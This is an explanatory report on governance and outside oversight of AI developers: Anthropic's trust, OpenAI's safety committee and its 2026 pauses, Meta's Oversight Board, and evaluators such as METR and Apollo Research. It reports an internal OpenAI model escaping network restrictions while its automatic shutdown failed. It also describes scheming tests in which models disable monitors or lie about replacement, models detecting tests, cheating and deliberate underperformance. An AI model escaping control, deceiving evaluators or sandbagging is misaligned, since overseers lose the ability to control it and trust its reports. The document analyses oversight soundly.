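The trust will matter more as the founders leave. Once their special share disappears, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which companies have used to slow hostile takeovers. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Earlier trustees will have chosen whoever holds the trust's five seats by then, without a vote by public shareholders.

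## Who can halt a release at OpenAI?

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the Safety and Security Committee can overrule him. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group. Anthropic's trust has no comparable authority over a release. The chair of OpenAI's committee has testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice, but he did not publicly identify the models. Management, rather than the committee, appears to have ordered the pauses that made the news in 2026.

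### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the nonprofit's board already controlled OpenAI's business. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker recounts that a staff revolt and pressure from investors restored him four days later, by which time most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone work for his successor. An AI developer depends on its researchers and investors, who may be able to undo a decision by leaving or withdrawing their money, even if no court would overturn it. The board also gave them little reason to accept Altman's dismissal, because it said he was not "consistently candid" without explaining what he had done. Directors who stopped a launch over a specific failed test might find more support, especially among the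 staff who ran the test.

Some early accounts linked the dismissal to a dispute about safety, but an independent review later attributed it to a breakdown in trust. Stokel-Walker notes that people still disagree about what happened. If the review is right, the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if the board blocked a dangerous model. Delaying a product for a month is a much smaller demand than removing a popular chief executive. But OpenAI's later directors know that their predecessors lost their seats after angering staff and investors, and halting an important model for a long time could anger both groups.

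### How the committee got its authority

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Earlier that month, two leaders of its safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and Leike had accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". OpenAI (2024) said the committee would only make recommendations to the full board. Its first four members were Altman and three other directors: Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Fortune (2024) expected Leike's criticisms to draw attention to Altman's role.

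Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, followed in August. Altman was still a member when OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment.

In September 2024 the board turned the committee into an oversight body that could stop a release. Kolter became its chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone stayed, while Altman and Taylor were no longer listed as members. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how independent the committee could be when all four members were also OpenAI directors. According to OpenAI, the committee had already reviewed the safety assessment of a new model, o1, and would receive regular reports on later models. In a paper for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's power as the authority "to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

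This was a real power, but it came from a resolution of OpenAI's own board, and a later board could presumably have withdrawn it without outside approval.

### The attorneys general's conditions

That changed when OpenAI restructured its business. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the commercial side. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began a review in October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are officially "all of humanity". After pressure from both offices and campaigners, OpenAI agreed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control.

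Both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 in return for commitments. The fullest public versions of those commitments are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The foundation received about 26% of the commercial company, then worth about $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that this share could have fallen to 22.3% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, if all of that money bought new shares.

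Whatever the size of its stake, the foundation controls OpenAI Group, the commercial company, through its Class N stock. This stock gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that can vote for directors. But unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation would lose money it could have spent on its charitable work if a halt lowered OpenAI's value.

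To limit that conflict, the two states restricted what directors may consider. On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance the two.

The committee stays within the foundation. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI must give both attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes, and must give California's advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

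If the committee ordered a halt and Altman launched anyway, the foundation could try to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors. But the foundation's board would have to decide to do so, and most of its members are also directors of the company. California could also act, because OpenAI agreed that a San Francisco court would settle disputes over the memorandum. Axon's ethics board had no such backing when the company ignored its duty to consult the board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, though the campaign still considered it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

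### From test result to launch

OpenAI's main safety rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

A release decision begins when the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, examines the test results and recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. In practice the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes management's final decision.

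If the advisory group wanted another month of work on a model and Altman disagreed, he could reject its advice, but the committee could then impose the delay. The committee could also delay a model that both Altman and the advisory group thought was ready. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, writes that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. This correctly describes the committee's authority, but it is less clear how closely the committee examines each model before launch, or which releases are large enough to reach it.

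The committee's information comes largely from the company. Kolter may attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors receive, including any additional material on safety. He has better access than most outside evaluators, but it will not help him if the people who prepare the board's papers leave something out or do not understand it. For example, there is no public evidence that anyone told the committee about the June alarm that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

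The power to halt releases would not have prevented that attack, because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally. The committee's remit covers "model development and deployment", so the committee might be able to stop a test or a training run by ordering the company to reduce a risk. However, the memorandum mentions only halting releases. Whether the committee can stop training probably depends on the wording of its contract with OpenAI, which the company has not published.

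### Who sits on the committee

Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. If the four members from 2024 all remain, the committee now has five members: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The last three also sit on the commercial company's board, so most of the committee would have duties to both organisations.

The overlap is larger on the foundation's full board, which had ten directors in early September. Not For Private Gain found that all except Kolter were also directors of the commercial company, and that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined the board in July, lead financial companies that buy OpenAI's products.

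Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the conditions protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. But when the same people sit on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI must train these directors every year in their separate duties, and the mission-only rule applies to them on both boards, but neither measure makes it easier for them to vote against a launch they helped to plan.

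Kolter's position is different because the conditions require the committee's chair to sit on the foundation's board and not on the commercial one. The two states also required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano appears to be that director, since he attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. California required a "current" director, which could have meant someone already on the board in 2025, but Delaware required only that there be two foundation-only directors.

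Christiano is an unusually strong appointment for reassuring OpenAI's critics, though an awkward one if the company wants to avoid criticism. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the training of models from human feedback, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his CAISI work.

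When he joined the board, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that these were rough personal estimates. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that, two months later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said that AI companies should stop some of their work on algorithms "right now".

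He can evidently criticise the industry in public while serving on the committee, but neither state's conditions give members a right to publish what they learn there. The conditions also do not stop the foundation's board from replacing members. Nine directors who also serve the company could choose a more accommodating committee, as long as its chair stayed off the commercial board.

### The delays and pauses of 2026

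The known cases in which OpenAI held back a model or stopped work on one are these:

| When it became public | What stopped or slowed | Reason given | Who acted, on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Releases of models not publicly identified | None | The committee, in two formal requests |
| 18 August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Management |
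| 25–26 September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | A model's escape on 20 September | Management |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Risk of unauthorised behaviour | Management, after researchers raised concerns |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the August slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

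The September pause followed a more worrying failure on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run by hand. OpenAI announced the pause days later, hours after disclosing separate incidents involving government websites (AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). On 23 October it said training had resumed, now without internet access for frontier models (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

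Press reports attribute both pauses to the company. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the August pause as a move by the company, and TechSpot's account of both does not mention the committee. Committee members may have pressed for a pause in private, but OpenAI was under heavy criticism at the time and would have had good reason to disclose any intervention by its independent overseers.

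GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of OpenAI withholding a finished model. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to the concerns of OpenAI's researchers and, again, does not mention the committee. This counts in management's favour, but it also means the case cannot show whether the committee would stop a model that management wanted to launch.

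In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said it had also held up releases on many other occasions by requesting more data before a final review. He recalled no pushback from the company.

The committee has slowed releases down but has never publicly blocked one. Kolter's evidence is valuable because he gave it in court, and because it describes a committee that asks for missing data, which is useful even if the committee never issues an order. But his evidence doesn't specify which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. His description would fit either a week's wait for a late test report or a month's delay over a serious danger. OpenAI's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very burdensome.

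### The critics and OpenAI

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since nothing showed that it had ever made the commercial company follow its values. Kolter's testimony seven months later supplied some evidence that it had, and the campaign Not For Private Gain accepts that evidence. The campaign now argues more narrowly that the committee may lack the means to do its job.

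The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for its charitable work. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization", an odd description of a body that can overrule the company on safety. OpenAI could reply that the committee draws on the company's own safety staff, and the conditions oblige the company to give the foundation staff and services for free. If the two disagree about what support is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee's lack of dedicated staff would be fairly easy to fix, though employees on loan from OpenAI would still depend for their careers on the company they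 were checking.

The committee also depends on safety teams that have had a turbulent year. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which may have made others warier of bringing bad news to the board.

Not For Private Gain also argues that OpenAI's rules have fallen behind its models. The company promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year but last updated it in April 2025. The framework contains no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI planned to write them before any model reached it. In OpenAI's own judgement, Astra reached that level before the safeguards were written, and the company had to work out its precautions as it went along. OpenAI announced in August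 that it would rewrite the framework. It has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI adopted that rule, the committee would have safety documentation to read before a dangerous run, not only before a launch.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. California can fine OpenAI for breaking it, but Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the Preparedness Framework and says it applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. If both are right, California cannot fine OpenAI for breaking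 some of its strongest promises, though the committee could still enforce them.

OpenAI's best evidence is that it has recently paused profitable work twice, withheld a model that fell short, and given a committee seat to Christiano, a researcher who says publicly that the company is not doing enough. The foundation presents his appointment as proof that it wants people who will "challenge prevailing assumptions". Yet Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents by the time Christiano joined, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views. The company had said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but not what the committee knew beforehand.

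Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the contract granting the committee its approval right, the 2024 resolution defining its authority, and an account of when it has used that authority. The contract matters most because it should settle which decisions count as "safety and security". Prospective shareholders will also want to know whether five part-time directors can hold back OpenAI's next model, since the company reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner.

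## What does Meta's Oversight Board show about boards outside the company?

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decision about a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, but it cannot change the company's rules or stop a product launch. Its 20 members, mostly experts on free speech and human rights, belong to a separate organisation, whereas Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee are part of the structures they oversee. The board has taken cases since October 2020, and several members now recommend its design to AI companies.

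### How the board works

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board in 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained millions of users' personal details without their consent, and critics blamed Facebook for helping hatred of the Rohingya spread in Myanmar. When Facebook published the board's charter a year later, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised that its rulings would bind the company even if he disagreed with them, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019).

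Facebook picked the first co-chairs, then chose the other founding members with them. The board now selects new members itself. Meta bars current and former employees and employees' spouses from membership, and it cannot dismiss a member. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer on the board, recalls in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that he kept asking at his interviews whether its rulings were binding, because he did not want to be "some kind of heat shield for Meta".

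Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot take back money it has committed if it dislikes a ruling. The board controls its own budget and staff.

Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can take their case to the board, and Meta can also refer difficult cases. The board chooses a small number, asks Meta questions and invites public comments. It then considers whether Meta followed its own rules and whether those rules comply with international human rights law. A ruling can take months, although the board can decide urgent cases within 30 days. Meta must leave the post up or take it down as the board orders. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta may reject these recommendations but must respond publicly within 60 days.

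The board used both powers in the case of Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol. On 5 May 2021 it ruled that Trump had broken the rules, but that Facebook had also broken them by setting no end date. Facebook then imposed a fixed-length suspension. The board also recommended a policy for handling crises, which the company created in August 2022.

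### More than 200 rulings

By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions on posts, and Yoshino says Meta has obeyed every one. The hardest test came in June 2023, when the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had wanted to leave it up. Board members feared that Hun Sen might expel Facebook or shut down the country's internet, but Meta complied.

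*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a critique in a Harvard law journal, argues that the board's rulings "technically bind no one" because it has no formal legal authority and exists only as long as Meta allows. The board relies on Meta's promise, in the board's charter, to obey its rulings. Meta has kept that promise even when doing so was risky, but it is unclear how the board could enforce it if Meta refused. By contrast, OpenAI and California have agreed on a court for enforcing OpenAI's promises to the state.

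The board decides very few of the appeals it receives. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* compares its 200-odd decisions with "millions" of requests. Even if "millions" meant only two million, the board would have decided about one in 10,000. Kate Klonick, a law professor who observed the board's creation from inside Facebook, guesses that it takes at most one case in 100,000. A user's chances are lower still, because some of the cases it decided came from Meta, not users.

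But Klonick thinks this criticism is misguided, since many of the cases are plain mistakes that Meta willingly corrects once somebody looks at them. Yoshino gives the example of a post that used a picture of a curtain to encourage transgender people to kill themselves. Meta's rules already prohibited it, and a moderator who understood the coded message would have removed it. The ruling dealt with one post, but the board also asked whether Meta was training its moderators to recognise such codes. Yoshino now believes the board's recommendations have had more effect than its rulings.

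### What the 75% includes

The Oversight Board says in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, that Meta has "implemented" 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos give roughly the same figure for recommendations that Meta adopted "either whole or in part", which is a much weaker claim.

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. That is a count of replies, and Turner's announcement gives no adoption rate to set beside the board's. Three quarters of 326 would be about 245, with about 80 that led to no change. The 245 would include both complete reforms and small concessions. These examples from the board's report show how much the results vary:

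| What the board asked Meta to do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tell users which rule their post broke | Meta has done this since 2024 |
| Stop automatically removing posts that use "shaheed", roughly "martyr" in Arabic, near the name of a banned person or group | Meta adopted most of the recommendations, and daily posts with the word and over 50,000 views rose by 19.5% |
| Explain how certain its software must be before it removes a post | Meta published more information, but not everything the board wanted |
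| Create a framework for assessing its work on elections | Meta said in June 2025 that it had; the board had not seen it in use |
| List the exceptions to its rules in one place | Meta was still studying whether this was feasible in 2025 |
| Publish data on how accurately it enforces its rules on violent speech | Meta has not provided the data |

The elections example shows that Meta can report a recommendation as implemented before the board has any evidence that the change works. In October 2026 the board's co-chairs issued a public statement about how Meta had handled elections, including Brazil's, and the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of posts.

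The board's data team tracks each recommendation by its own method and asks Meta for proof, so the 75% figure is more credible than one from Meta would be. But the board is still measuring its own success. An outside researcher with the same evidence could separate full adoption from partial and give more weight to recommendations that required Meta to give something up.

Some of the changes were large. After the board criticised Meta's policy on manipulated media, the company began labelling AI-generated content. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users saw labels on more than 360 million items. They clicked the labels on only 6 million items, so it is less clear how many people the labels informed.

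### What the board could not see or prevent

The board depends on Meta for much of its information and admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". For example, a whistleblower revealed cross-check, a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them, which left some harmful posts up for weeks or months. The board was effective once it knew about the system. It investigated, Meta admitted to "a lack of governance", and the board made 32 recommendations. By the first half of 2023, Meta had cut the time needed to resolve most cases in the queue by 96%.

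The board's jurisdiction is also narrow. At first it reviewed posts that Facebook had removed, and it later gained the power to review posts left up, then posts on Threads. It did not review Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts, which users had long complained about, until a pilot began in 2026.

In January 2025, Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* notes that Meta also stopped looking for many kinds of prohibited posts and would now remove them only if a user complained. Meta had sometimes sought the board's advice on major policies but did not consult it on these changes. The board said Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's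 fact-check ending decree*. Most of Axon's ethics board resigned over a similar surprise, but Meta's board stayed and began examining the new hate speech policy.

The episode also exposed a weakness in the board's binding rulings. The board first applies Meta's own rules, so Meta can change the results of future cases by rewriting those rules. The board uses human rights law as a second standard because Meta cannot rewrite it. But if the board finds that a rule violates that law, its binding ruling covers only the post in question. It can recommend that Meta change the rule but cannot require it.

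Meta did consult the board about expanding Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts. By September 2026, Meta was testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checkers. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported the board's warning that the notes were not a sufficient substitute and that dropping fact-checking could cause real-world harm. Meta will have to respond to that advice, but it can still replace the fact-checkers.

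### Funding until 2028

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's 2026 budget and signalled further cuts, and staff expected layoffs. It was also referring fewer cases to the board. Meta replied that it had committed money through 2028 and that "nothing has changed", but a source told Engadget that the company had handed over only half of the 2028 funds.

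A month later the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta would add enough to the trust to fund the board's work through 2028, and would continue to refer cases and answer recommendations. Social Media Today, citing Reuters, put the amount at $13 million, less than 5% of the at least $280 million that Meta had already given the board.

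The trust therefore protects the board from being punished for a particular ruling, but not from the company losing interest. As the money runs down, members and staff have more reason to worry about the next payment. A company could reduce this worry by adding a year's funding every year, so that the board always had, say, four years of funding left. The company would then have to announce its withdrawal long before the board closed.

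In *What We're Working on Next*, Carozza (2026) promised that the board would engage with more companies and work on the safeguards in large language models. Some AI companies have privately shown interest, according to Engadget's source, but the board cannot work for them unless Meta agrees to change its governing documents. By April, Meta had not agreed, although a month earlier Turner had praised the board on Meta's behalf as a potential "industry-wide resource". The board's members know confidential details of Meta's systems, and Meta now competes with the interested companies in AI.

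In July, the Oversight Board tested AI models on its own initiative. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) covers models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and raises the concern that some restrict political expression. Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) describes the work as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta. None of these companies has to respond to the findings the way Meta must respond to a recommendation.

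### What the members propose for AI

Board members have argued for similar oversight of AI since at least December 2025, when Carozza and Nossel (2025) drew lessons from their experience with Meta in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. The most detailed proposal came from Yoshino and Lemos in July 2026. They want AI companies to create independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. They want these bodies to have irrevocable funding and members from around the world who serve fixed, staggered terms. The company would have to respond publicly to every decision and recommendation, and everyone would know in advance which are binding.

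They also want the overseers to apply standards that the company can't change when it finds them inconvenient. Those might come from human rights law or from commitments the company has already made. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out principles for its Claude models, is a possible source. But Yoshino and Lemos cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel's complaint that it has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise users' rights. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (September 2026) also discusses the design of AI oversight.

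On 1 October the Oversight Board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to a summary by Sina Finance (2026), the board called for overseers who have varied backgrounds, do not work in isolation and are independent of the companies they oversee. The board itself only partly meets the last condition, because Meta is its main source of money. An article in Just Security concedes that the board's origin in Meta is a flaw, and recommends combining such boards with watchdog groups, academic laboratories and councils of users.

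The board's members may have an interest in promoting it, since AI companies could replace Meta as its source of work and money. But they are also unusually well placed to know its shortcomings, and two of them, Yoshino and Lemos, call it "far from perfect". Yoshino doubts that AI companies will create anything similar until a crisis forces them to. Klonick reports that people at other social media companies considered setting up boards after Facebook did, but decided their reputations were not bad enough to need one. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack with a brief outside inquiry, a much smaller commitment than a permanent board.

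### Posts and models

If Meta wrongly removes a post, the board can restore it. The post may have missed an election or a news cycle by then, but the damage is usually limited. A mistaken decision to release an AI model may be irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it, but can't undo a cyberattack or take back instructions for growing a pathogen. A board for AI releases would therefore have to decide before the launch. Even the Oversight Board's urgent procedure takes up to 30 days, while Corvane, the invented developer with a failed pathogen test, had a week.

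The board also relies on people to appeal. People whose posts Meta removes have a reason to do so, as do people whom a post threatens. But someone who gets useful help with a weapon from a chatbot has no reason to complain, and the potential victims don't know about the conversation. An AI oversight board that waited for appeals would therefore hear about refused requests and closed accounts far more often than about dangerous answers.

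Judging a model also takes different skills. Members can read a disputed post and ask experts on the region what it means, but to find out whether a model will help with a biological attack, they would need specialists to test it with its safeguards removed and to examine the company's own results, including those from tests it discarded. Frazier doubts that any board would have enough expertise, time and resources for the largest decisions about AI. Human rights law would also help less than it does with speech, because it does not specify what chance of a catastrophe is acceptable. The company's published safety framework would be a better standard, provided the company could not rewrite it just before a launch.

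The Oversight Board's methods would transfer more easily to disputes between chatbot companies and their users than to decisions about model releases. Companies constantly decide when a chatbot may discuss suicide or refuse a political request, and when to close an account. They can correct many of these decisions and could apply the reasoning from one case to thousands of others. A board reviewing model releases could copy the Oversight Board's secure funding and published reasons, but it would also need its own testers inside the developer so that it would not have to rely on the developer's account of the evidence.

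## What can nonprofit evaluators learn from inside a developer?

Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, have worked in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can look up information that an outside board would have to request, and they can publish their conclusions, but they cannot stop a release. Most evaluators see far less of the companies they examine.

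### METR, Apollo Research and Transluce

METR assesses what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR also reviews companies' risk reports and investigates incidents, including the Hugging Face attack.

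Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they pursue a goal of their own while appearing to cooperate. In a typical test, the model gets a task and finds evidence among its files that its developers plan to replace it. The testers check whether it switches off the software that monitors it or lies about what it did. A bad result shows that the model will behave this way in at least some circumstances, but not how often it would in ordinary work.

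Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates incidents and makes Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents have done. It also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that sets standards for independent oversight (Transluce's *Governance* page lists its publications).

### What each level of access can support

| What the evaluator gets | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot settle |
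|---|---|---|
| The public model | The model can do a dangerous task, because testers saw it succeed | The model cannot do the task; safeguards or a weak test may have hidden the ability |
| A pre-release model | The model has a fault that the company can still fix before launch | The final version will behave the same way |
| Records of the model's reasoning | The model probably did not fail the tests on purpose | The model wrote down everything that influenced it |
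| Internal documents | The company's evidence does or does not justify its conclusion | The company has disclosed all the evidence |
| A place inside the company | Staff follow the safety practices that the company describes | Nobody is hiding anything, and the next model will be safe too |

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. METR had fuller access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025. It used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it determine that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming deliberately and revealed many cases of cheating (METR's *Progress Report* (2025)). Test scores alone could have misled METR, since cheating raises them and deliberate underperformance lowers them. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident in its results, though the answers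 were useful only if OpenAI had answered accurately.

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. For its first review, METR received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. An interview lets the evaluator follow up on an evasive answer, which it cannot do with a document.

Evaluators almost never get a frontier model's weights, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They usually send their test questions to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer could read them, keep them and train its next model to pass the test. In August 2026, researchers described a pilot in which AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini without revealing the questions to Google. Hardware checks helped keep each side's secrets from the other, but the evaluators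 still had to trust Google for part of the process.

### Short tests and models that notice them

Companies often give evaluators a model only shortly before launch, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo ran into both problems with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card for the model, a technical document published at launch, records that Apollo received an early version in late January 2026, less than two weeks before release. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo decided it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment, and gave no formal assessment.

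That result was useful, even though it supported no verdict on the model. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do at work. Better disguised tests may help for a while. An evaluator inside the company can also read records of the model's ordinary work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

Evaluators can avoid the rush before a launch by examining a company at regular intervals. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally, including that some might start running outside their developers' control. In a later progress report, METR (2026) wrote that deeper access had let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats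 its earlier work needed. It considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at release. The Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test, supports METR's view. But a four-week window can miss a lot, and all four companies took part voluntarily.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026, 186 pages) argues that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe as of July. One part covers misalignment, where a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic breaks its argument into eight claims. It says its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also considers severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, and expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the harm that misaligned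 models might attempt.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

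The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider reading only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. METR could correct that impression without publishing the examples.

METR saw nothing else for this review, which Jurkovic and colleagues describe as relatively lightweight. METR could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but not whether Anthropic had left out evidence or described its monitoring accurately. Anthropic deserves some credit for including the unflattering examples in the document it gave METR. It also had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. But if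 Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have known that the monitoring was weaker than it looked.

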